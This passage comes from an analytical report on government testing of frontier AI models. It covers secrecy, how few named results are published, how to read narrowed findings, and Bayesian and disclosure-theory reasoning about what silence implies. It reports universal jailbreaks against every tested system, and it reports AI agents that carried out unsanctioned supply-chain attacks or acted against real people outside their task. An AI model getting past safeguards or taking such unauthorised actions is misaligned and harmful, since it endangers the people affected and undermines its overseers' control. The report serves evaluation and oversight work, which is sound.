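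In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the reports about Mythos 5.1 by naming GPT-6 Astra as a model the institute had tested. Astra was already public, so the statement probably did no commercial harm. But it suggests that the government will name a tested model to answer criticism, and that commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for silence after a launch than before it.

In September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of members that scrutinizes government, complained of trouble meeting the institute. Such committees can hear evidence in private, so a meeting would not have required the institute to make any result public. If the committee struggles to talk to the testers, it can do little to check whether ministers are selecting results fairly.

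### Arguments for and against secrecy

No American official has publicly made a detailed case for the June halt. The order itself comes closest, stating that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities in Britain. Even Budd, who wanted the center to publish, wrote, "We can’t ignore the risk of exfiltration of technology by our adversaries".

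Several reasons probably lie behind these statements. If testers publish the tasks in a benchmark, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. If testers publish the threshold, a developer can aim just below it. If they report that a certain model is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, criminals learn which model to jailbreak and foreign spies learn which one to steal. The tests can also reveal what the government knows about weapons or about weaknesses in American networks.

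Budd argues for openness because publishing findings "benefits future researchers and nurtures the entire research ecosystem". The organizations that wrote to the White House in September argued for fairness between companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, was more concerned with who makes the decisions. She told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

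The AP compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is fair for buyers, who have a similar interest in knowing what a product does when something goes wrong. But unlike crash-test data, a full record of a successful cyberattack may well help someone carry out the next one.

Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. This is mainly an argument for collecting less information or guarding it better, because publishing a short conclusion would not make the stored details any safer.

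The security case for withholding is stronger for a test's contents (the tasks, the prompts that worked and the exact threshold) than for its conclusion. An attacker who saw only the 12-point result of the invented trial would learn little except that the model is useful. That could be worth protecting before release, while few people know what the model can do. After release, attackers can try the model themselves, though an official finding might still save them some effort.

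The security argument for withholding information is weakest for the rules about testing. An attacker would learn almost nothing about what any model can do from the framework's legal basis or the name of the official who approves a report. The government has nevertheless withheld the entire framework and every record it found on the framework's legal basis.

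## What has been published, and how should a narrowed finding be read?

Most government tests of AI models never lead to a public report that names the model. The two institutes together have published about 14 such reports since late 2024. By the last known totals, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations and the British institute had tested more than 30 models. Many of the published findings also lack something a reader needs to judge uplift, such as the model's name, a comparison with people working without AI, or the number of attempts behind a failure.

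### Counting the reports

The American total comes from the May 2026 announcement of new access agreements, in which NIST wrote that the center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". This figure counts finished tests, and NIST did not mention publishing any of them. The British total comes from an answer to Parliament on October 28, 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, in which Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, said the UK institute had tested over 30 models.

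For comparison with these totals, the public record here includes only reports that focus on named models and that an institute published itself. The US center has published eight. Two are joint reports with the British institute from late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the other six cover Chinese models. NIST's list of the center's updates omits one of the joint reports and the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, so it may omit others too.

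Nine of UK AISI's listed posts have the tested models' names in the title or summary. Seven cover closed American models and two cover Chinese open-weight models. Counting posts with the names only in the text would add a few more.

| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Official count of tests | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | Over 30 models (October 2025) |
| Own reports published by about then | 5 (2 on American models, 3 on Chinese) | 2 (both on American models) |
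| Own reports by fall 2026 | 8 (2 American, 6 Chinese) | 9 (7 American, 2 Chinese) |
| Sections in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | At least 1 | At least 3 |

Three joint reports appear in both columns, which is why the total is 14 and not 17.

By this count, the US center had published about one report for every eight evaluations, and the UK institute one for every 15 models. These ratios are rough because a center that tests a model before release and again afterward may count two evaluations, while one report can cover several models. For its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the US center tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and, according to NIST, ran four American models for comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The public therefore has some of the center's results for American models, but only as a comparison for Chinese ones.

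The American ratio could also be too high. NIST's phrase "such evaluations" seems to refer to work done under the access agreements, which would exclude the tests of Chinese open-weight models. In that case, only the two joint reports of 2024 came from the 40 evaluations, a ratio of one in 20.

By any count, most tests have no report of their own. The US center is not known to have published a report focused on an American closed model since December 2024. The UK institute has published more since then, but three of its seven posts on closed models are about models misbehaving on their own initiative, not about the help they give attackers. Judging by titles and summaries, none of its posts since 2024 is about the biological or chemical abilities of a named closed model.

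### Results without model names

The broadest publication from either institute doesn't link its results to particular models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute wrote that it wanted to show trends rather than compare models or developers.

The report does include a direct measurement of uplift. People without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

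An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of success, which are successes divided by failures, so a ratio of 4.7 does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, its odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54% with AI. If only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would imply a rate of about 20% with AI. The institute did not give the two success rates alongside the ratio, so the gain could be 34 percentage points, 15 points or some other number. The invented trial used earlier in this report, in which success rose from 20% to 32%, has an odds ratio of about 1.9.

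This is good evidence that AI had given novices real help with a dangerous written task by late 2025. It is much weaker evidence about any one product, since readers don't know which models the participants used or whether the developers had switched off the safeguards.

The report's comparison of safeguards also doesn't name the systems. The institute needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later. A company choosing between the two can't tell from the report which one took longer to jailbreak.

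For laboratory work, the institute published even less. It wrote that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no result for a comparison group. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, because persistent people probably ask more questions and do better anyway. The institute said it aimed to release more of this research, but no title or summary in its list of posts, the newest dated October 26, 2026, describes such a study.

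Leaving out names may have made some of these results easier to publish, because no developer has to defend its product against a pooled figure and competitors learn little from it. The omission matters less to readers who want to know whether AI in general has made an attack easier than to those who want to know whether a particular model has.

### Other ways findings get narrower

Some reports name the model but compare it only with other models. The US center's evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI put the same model and GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the American one combines many kinds of ability.

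Readers can infer little about danger from a lag unless they know what the leading models could do at the earlier date. A lag can also make the gap in capability seem larger than it is. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported an estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as the leader's. If the leader can do ten hours of an expert's work, the trailing model can do roughly three and a half to five and a half, which an attacker would find useful. The 2024 report on o1 also relied mainly on comparisons with older models.

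A report can also cover one field less fully than another. The institutes' first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is an early example. It covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and each institute ran its own tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The results came out four weeks after the model's release on October 22, 2024. The public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives what the institutes called a "snapshot of the findings" in each field. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) indicates that only the American results were available for biology. A reader who saw both governments' names on the cover could easily have assumed that both had published biology results.

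More often, an institute reports what a model can do but not how much it helps people. In the Trends Report, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. The experts averaged 44% on the biology version, so the models must have scored about 83%. The questions were written, and other models graded the answers. A novice using such a model probably does better in the lab, and the institute's internal studies suggest this, but the 83% doesn't show how much better.

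Safeguard flaws usually become public after the developer has fixed them, as with the attack on ChatGPT Agent that the US center reported to OpenAI in 2025. There are good reasons for this order, but it makes the finding sound more reassuring than it should, because each fix blocks only one way around the safeguards. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With those jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have. After testers have found and fixed three flaws, a fourth therefore probably remains. The effort needed to find the last flaw would be more informative than the number fixed, but developers rarely publish it.

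Finally, the developer may write the summary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on the US center's and the UK institute's cyber tests, which both start on page 33, and the next topic starts on page 34. The UK institute also published its own post on GPT-5.5, so readers can check OpenAI's summary of the British work against it. The US center has no known report on the model, so the main public account of what the American government found is a page or less of OpenAI's card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has two sections on UK institute tests, one on the model's alignment and one on how easily people can monitor it.

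### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Some findings reach publication without being narrowed. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, in April 2026, and the UK institute reported strong results for it that same month. The institute published a similar post on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon after.

According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later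 became the second model to finish the attack, also in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms and started with access to the network. It concluded in the post that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, but left open whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

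Neither evaluation compared people working with and without the model, so neither measured uplift. But the gap between a model's ability and the uplift it gives is much smaller in hacking than in biology. If a model can complete a 20-hour attack alone, it can do almost all of the attack for someone with no hacking skill, as long as that person can start it and has a way into the network and past any safeguards. In biology, someone who gets a perfect laboratory protocol still has to carry it out by hand.

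These posts show that the institute can promptly publish a serious finding about a named closed model, but they are weaker evidence that it can publish one the developer would rather hide. Anthropic had already presented Mythos Preview as dangerous and, as Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* recounts, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics suspected the company of exaggerating. The British results supported its account and gave outsiders numbers to check it against. They also gave the skeptics some support, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score on the simulated attack.

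A post from September 28, 2026, is a better test of independence. In it, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company would be unlikely to advertise this finding, though it concerns the model's own behavior and not its usefulness to attackers.

### What a failed attempt rules out

In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. Within about a month, the institute had received a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The April failure was therefore not proof that the model couldn't carry out such an attack.

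The earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts leads to a general formula for how much a failure rules out. Setting the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

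| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. The shortcut gives too high a figure for very small tests, but it errs on the cautious side and is easy to do without a calculator.

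Small numbers of attempts are normal. The institute usually repeated each task ten times per model for the Trends Report, and it averaged five runs for the newer models on the hacking challenges in the Mythos Preview post. Five failures on a single challenge are compatible with a success rate of almost one in two. A statement about the one challenge that no model solved is therefore much less reliable than an average over dozens of challenges.

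The institute did not state how many attempts the first version of Mythos Preview made at Cooling Tower. If it made ten, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them 35% of the time. The newer version may be much better, as its results suggest, but part of the change could be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%.

The same calculation works for people. If 20 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and none succeeds, up to 14% of similar novices might still be able to do it, or as many as 28 out of 200. That is not very reassuring when an attack could kill thousands. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

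The calculation accounts only for chance, and it applies only to the version, tools and tasks that the testers used. All three have made a difference in the UK institute's work.

- Version. Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved without a new model name. A report on "Mythos Preview" can become outdated while the product on sale still has that name.
- Tools. After two weeks of work on the software around one leading model, the institute's testers raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, as UK AISI reported in 2025.
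- Computing budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest challenges every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit.
- Tasks. Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation, so the failure gave almost no information about its skill with industrial controls.

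More attempts would not have fixed any of these problems. With a low token limit, a model could fail all 300 attempts at a task that attackers without that limit could complete, and the calculated upper bound on its success rate would still be 1%. That bound therefore reflects only the minimum uncertainty that remains when every attempt fails.

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest challenges on every run. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours. Because the model never failed, the institute could no longer tell how much harder a task would have to be before it did.

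### How to read common phrases

The wordings below are typical of institute reports and system cards. They are not quotations from any one document.

| Wording | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no significant uplift" | The study could not distinguish the measured difference from zero | How large an effect the study could have missed, whether the comparison group had an older model, and whether refusals were on |
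| "The model performs similarly to its predecessor" | The new release changed little on these tests | How much both models help compared with having no AI |
| "The model trails the frontier by eight months" | It roughly matches the best models of eight months earlier on that measure | Whether those models already gave attackers real help |
| "The model did not complete the task" | Its success rate is probably below about 3/n for n independent attempts under the same conditions | Results with a newer version, better tools, a larger budget or a different task |
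| "The model outperforms experts on technical questions" | It has strong knowledge of the subject | Whether a novice who uses it does better in practice |
| "Frontier models raised novices' odds of success" | One or more recent models gave uplift on that task | Which models they were, the actual success rates, and whether the result carries over to the laboratory |
| "The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts" | It can carry out the attack under the test conditions | The exact success rate, and its performance against active defenders |
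| "Testers found vulnerabilities, which we have fixed" | The safeguards failed at least once, and the developer has addressed the known routes | Whether other routes exist, and how dangerous the model's answers would be |
| "Government institutes tested the model before release" | The testers had some access | What they found, which version they had and for how long |

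## What does silence say about uplift?

When an institute publishes nothing about a model, the probability that the model gives attackers real help usually changes by only a few percentage points. It rises if reassuring results are more likely to be published than alarming ones, and falls if they are less likely. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, mostly for companies that stay quiet about their own products. Their work identifies the conditions under which a reader should take silence as bad news, but few of them hold for government testing of AI.

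### Five routes to silence

A model can lack a public result for at least five reasons:

- Nobody tested it. The developer refused access, or the institute was busy with other models.
- The institute tested it, found nothing worrying and saw no need for a report.
- The institute found uplift, but the developer kept the finding out of print.
- The institute found uplift, but the government kept the result to itself. The June 2026 instruction to the US center could have had this effect.
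- The institute intends to publish but has not done so yet.

Some of these reasons have nothing to do with the model. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a model launched in those weeks has no British cyber result, the pause may be the only reason.

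Publication delays can also mislead readers. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but published its own report on September 28, some weeks after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers simulated every action and had OpenAI's cyber filters switched off so that they could see what the model would attempt. A reader who looked for this report in mid-September would have found nothing, even though the institute had already run the tests.

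An outsider usually can't tell which of these routes led to silence. British ministers won't disclose which models the institute has seen, and the US center publishes no list of its evaluations. A reader should sharply raise an earlier estimate of a model's danger on learning that officials were withholding a finding of uplift, but would have little reason to change it on learning that nobody had tested the model.

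### When readers should assume the worst

The classic argument for treating silence as bad news comes from two papers published in 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission when the buyer buys more. The salesman may conceal any piece but can't misreport it. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision, and he credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

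In an invented example, five developers each have a test result for their own model, and everyone knows that they do. The results are uplifts of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 percentage points. Each developer may publish its result or stay silent, and wants its model to seem as harmless as possible.

1. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 8 points, for each model. The developers with 0 and 4 points look worse than they should, so they publish.
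2. The silent models now have 8, 12 and 16 points, an average of 12. The developer with 8 points publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 14, so the developer with 12 points publishes.
4. Only the developer with 16 points is still silent, and readers know exactly what that means.

Economists call this process unraveling. In Milgrom's general proof, a salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either, and the salesman has hidden nothing that matters. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

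The result holds only if the buyer can detect withholding. Milgrom acknowledged that this was an extreme assumption, since the buyer would have to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that a silent manager may have nothing to report. A later paper, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that sellers with bad enough news can then hide among sellers who have no information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds that disclosure is only partial when investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information.

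Suppose the example has five more developers with untested models, whose uplift would also average 8 points. The developers with 0, 4 and 8 points still publish, but those with 12 and 16 can now stay silent along with the five untested ones. The average uplift of the seven silent models is (5 × 8 + 12 + 16) / 7, or 9.7 points. Silence still suggests above-average uplift, but readers should now assume 9.7 points instead of 16.

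Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper on disclosure reached a related result by assuming that everyone has information but that releasing it harms them. As Zhu (2015) summarizes it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the manager sets a threshold, releases news above it and withholds news below it. In the example with five developers, suppose that publishing harms a developer as much as 5 extra points of uplift would, perhaps because the report reveals trade secrets. Only the developers with 0 and 4 points publish, and the three that stay silent average 12 points. Outsiders can't distinguish the developer with 8 points, the average for all five, from the one with 16.

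### The tester is not the seller

Government testing meets one of Milgrom's conditions fairly well. Institutes and developers may leave things out, but they are unlikely to publish an invented result, because the other party would know and users can test a released model themselves.

Silence about uplift rarely meets the condition that everyone knows the silent party has the information. That condition holds only when a developer or minister has disclosed that a test took place, and even then readers may not know whether it covered biology, chemistry or hacking. Publishing also has risks, because it can breach a confidentiality agreement, help attackers or cause an institute to lose access to the next model.

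The biggest difference is that Milgrom's salesman has an obvious motive, while an institute's motives conflict. An institute doesn't earn more when a model seems safe, but it may want to publish alarming results to show that its work matters, or withhold them to stay on good terms with a developer or the White House. Silence is mildly reassuring if the institute cares more about proving its worth, and mildly worrying if it cares more about good relations. Readers who don't know which motive is stronger can't use the unraveling argument to interpret its silence.

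Developers, like salesmen, have a reason to leave out unfavorable results. A system card that mentions a government test without giving its result therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if the company has published favorable results before. But the developer may have agreed not to publish the result, perhaps under the secret American framework for voluntary testing.

Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst one reported. It is sensible to read a system card's half page on a government test the same way. If it includes three comparisons, the unreported ones were probably no more favorable to the developer.

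Readers are often less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

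Readers of AI test results get little of this feedback, because withheld findings seldom come out later. They may therefore keep treating silence as harmless, which removes a developer's main reason to disclose findings. The experiment gives readers reason to be more suspicious of developers than most probably are. It is less informative about the institutes, because its senders had a clear interest in what receivers believed, and the institutes' interest is less clear.

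### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule can replace these general arguments with numbers. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody outside the institutes knows the true ones:

- Before looking for a report, a reader believes there is a 30% chance that a model provides uplift. This is the prior.
- The chance that an institute tested the model is 80%, whether or not it provides uplift.
- If the model provides uplift, a test detects it 60% of the time.
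- If it doesn't, a test wrongly reports uplift 5% of the time.

It is easiest to follow the calculation with 10,000 imaginary models, of which 3,000 provide uplift and 7,000 do not.

| | Models with uplift | Models without uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 600 | 1,400 |
| Tested, positive result | 1,440 | 280 |
| Tested, null result | 960 | 5,320 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 |

Of the 1,720 models with a positive result, 84% provide uplift. Of the 6,280 with a null result, 15% also provide it, because the tests often miss it. Among untested models, the rate remains 30%. Silent models come from all three groups, so the right estimate for a silent model depends on the proportion from each.

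The numbers of silent models with and without uplift depend on which results are published. Suppose that 30% of positive results and 30% of null results are published. The silent models with uplift then consist of 600 that were not tested, 1,008 with unpublished positive results (70% of 1,440) and 672 with unpublished null results (70% of 960), for a total of 2,280. The same steps give 5,320 silent models without uplift. Of the 7,600 silent models, 2,280 have uplift, or 30%, so silence does not change the estimate.

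The table repeats these steps for two other publication patterns. In each sum, the numbers are untested models, unpublished positives and unpublished nulls.

| Share published | Silent models with uplift | Silent models without uplift | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of positives, 30% of nulls | 600 + 1,008 + 672 = 2,280 | 1,400 + 196 + 3,724 = 5,320 | 30% |
| 10% of positives, 40% of nulls | 600 + 1,296 + 576 = 2,472 | 1,400 + 252 + 3,192 = 4,844 | 34% |
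| 90% of positives, 40% of nulls | 600 + 144 + 576 = 1,320 | 1,400 + 28 + 3,192 = 4,620 | 22% |

The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. It is the probability of silence if the model provides uplift, divided by the probability of silence if it doesn't. When alarming results are the ones held back, there is silence about 2,472 of the 3,000 models with uplift (82.4%) and 4,844 of the 7,000 without (69.2%), so the ratio is 1.19. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by 1.19 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34% probability of uplift. When alarming results usually come out, the ratio is 0.44 / 0.66, or 0.67, and the probability falls from 30% to 22%.

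A general formula shows why the effect is so often small. Let t be the chance of testing, d the detection rate, f the false alarm rate, and p and n the shares of positive and null results that get published. Then:

P(silence if uplift) − P(silence if no uplift) = t × (d − f) × (n − p)

If any of the three factors is zero, silence is no evidence either way. This happens if nobody tests, if the tests can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, or if positive and null results are equally likely to be made public. In the pattern that leads to 34%, the difference is 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.3, or only 0.13.

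Even a strong bias in which results are published can't change the estimate much if few are published at all. The US center has published roughly one report for every eight evaluations. At that rate, the 8,000 tests in the example would produce 1,000 reports and leave 9,000 models without one. The estimate for a model without a report would be 24% if every report were positive and 32% if every report were null. With these inputs, no selection of results could move the estimate outside that range. For the biological abilities of named closed models, where the institutes have published almost nothing in two years, the estimate should stay very close to the prior.

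The calculation treats uplift as something an AI model either provides or doesn't, so a reader has to choose a field and a level of help before using it. It also assumes that a model's chance of being tested doesn't depend on how capable it is. If developers shared 90% of harmless models for testing but only 60% of dangerous ones, and 30% of results were published whatever they showed, silence would still raise the estimated chance of uplift to about 32%.

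### Which facts matter most

The next table starts from the pattern in which 10% of positives and 40% of nulls come out, and changes the inputs.

| Change | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| No change | 34% |
| The prior is 10% | 12% |
| The prior is 50% | 54% |
| Tests detect 90% of uplift | 36% |
| The reader knows that a test took place | 35% |
| 90% of positives come out | 22% |
| 90% of nulls come out | 48% |
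| 90% of nulls come out, and the reader knows that a test took place | 64% |

When the government has published no report on a model, a reader's estimate of whether the model is dangerous depends mostly on the prior. The reader will usually learn more from other evidence, such as the developer's own tests, results for similar models or an open-weight model of about the same ability, than from the lack of a report.

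After the prior, publication policy matters most, especially the share of null results an institute publishes. If an institute nearly always published its null results, a missing report would suggest that the result was not null. Under present practice, a null result is about as likely to go unpublished as any other.

Knowing that a model was tested rules out the lack of a test as the reason for silence. This strengthens whatever evidence silence already provides, but doesn't change its direction. When alarming results are held back, knowing about the test raises the estimate only from 34% to 35%. When 90% of alarming results are published, it lowers the estimate from 22% to 18%. If all results are equally likely to be published, the estimate stays the same.

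Knowing that a model was tested is most valuable when the publication policy is strict. Suppose an institute published every null result and no positive ones. If readers knew it had tested a certain model, silence would mean a positive result, as in Milgrom's case, and the estimated probability of uplift would be 84%. If there were still a 20% chance that nobody had tested the model, the estimate would be only 55%. A little doubt about testing gives a lot of protection to whoever is withholding bad news, which is the problem Dye described.

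If readers know that an institute did not test a model, they know there is no unpublished result behind its silence. Anthropic reportedly did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before launch, so the lack of a British pre-release finding isn't evidence about what British testers found. The reason no test took place may still be informative, for example if a government is keeping its country's strongest models from foreign testers.

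The time since release also matters. Suppose 90% of positive results and 40% of null results will eventually come out, but only a tenth of those reports appear in the first week. After a week of silence, the estimate should fall only from 30% to 29.5%. If the silence lasts until all the reports have had time to appear, the estimate should fall to 22%.

### Would an alarming result come out anyway?

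Some people would object that these calculations leave out leaks and visible reactions. If testers found that a model could help a novice build a weapon, someone would tell a reporter, the developer would delay the launch, or the government would step in. On this view, a launch with none of these signs is reassuring even if no institute publishes anything.

Events in 2026 give the argument some support. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on Astra because its internal tests "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*). OpenAI had run the tests over the previous few days, so the finding became public quickly. In late September, Google restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited release (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

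Governments have acted visibly too, as with the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

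But a delay or restriction can have a cause other than uplift. OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It did so because the model showed concerning autonomous behavior in tests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026). Such behavior is a danger from the model itself, and a model could show it without giving attackers any useful help.

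Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on November 30, is harder to interpret. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release that gives the company time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. "Unauthorized hacking" could mean hacking by criminals who use the model or by a model that exceeds its instructions, and only the first would be uplift.

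The evidence has other gaps. The Astra announcement came from the developer's own tests, so it shows that a company may disclose its own findings, but not that an institute's findings become public. The specific dangers given in these reports all involve hacking or the model's own behavior, not biology. A company can also respond to a biological finding by tightening a filter, and customers may not notice the change.

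The leaks that became public in 2026 also contained no unpublished uplift results. Reporters learned of the instruction to stop publishing and of the White House request to keep models from British testers, but both were matters of policy. Officials who dislike a policy may be willing to describe it to a reporter, while describing a weapons test could be a crime. In October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. That may bring more incidents to light, but not test results showing that a model helps novices, since those are not incidents.

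The same arithmetic applies to the absence of a leak or visible action. Suppose that 40% of silent models with serious cyber uplift lead to a leak or visible action, as do 10% of those without it, for other reasons. The likelihood ratio for seeing neither is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, which lowers the earlier 34% to 25%. This more than cancels the effect of officials holding back alarming results. For biological uplift, where a quiet fix is easier, the figures might be 15% and 10%, giving a ratio of 0.94 and lowering the estimate only to about 33%.

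The objection is therefore a good one for dramatic cyber abilities, because developers and governments have repeatedly reacted to them in public. It is much weaker for moderate uplift, such as a model that raises novices' success in the laboratory from 20% to 32%. Nobody has to delay a launch over a result like that, and few people would risk their jobs to leak it.

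## How should forecasting questions treat a missing report?

A forecasting question asks how likely something is to happen by a certain date. After that date, someone resolves it, usually as YES or NO, so that the platform can score or pay the forecasters. If the question is whether an institute will report substantial uplift and the institute publishes nothing, it resolves as NO, however dangerous the model may be. The question's writer can avoid this by making the question void if no report appears, but then many questions will never be scored.

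### Why silence becomes a NO

Most questions name a resolution source, the body or document that decides the answer. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, calls it the "Source Agency". In Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, which covers releases of AI models, the source agency is the developer, and revisions after the contract expires don't count. Under another Kalshi contract, the outcome is whatever the source agency has documented at expiry, so a report published a week later doesn't help someone who bet on it.

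Forecasting questions usually default to NO, as did a Polymarket question about federal review of new AI models. According to Struct's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30*, the question would resolve YES if President Trump created such a review by the deadline, and NO otherwise. The primary source for resolving it was official federal information, with a consensus of credible reporting as a fallback.

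This default works well for events that leave a public trace, such as a signed order, and for questions about publication itself. Manifold's *CPI data released for October 2025* asked whether the US government would release an inflation figure after a shutdown had stopped staff from collecting the data. It was to resolve NO if no figure came out by January 31, 2026, which was appropriate because the question was about release. But a positive uplift result can stay unpublished in government files for years, so a NO on whether an institute will report one is only weak evidence that none exists.

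### How large the gap is

The silence model's illustrative inputs (30% for uplift, 80% for testing, 60% for detection and 5% for a false alarm) can show the size of the problem. The question "Will the institute report substantial uplift from this model?" resolves YES only if the institute tests the model, gets a positive result and publishes it.

- Real uplift, tested and detected: 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.144
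- No uplift, tested, false alarm: 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.028
- Any positive result: 0.144 + 0.028 = 0.172

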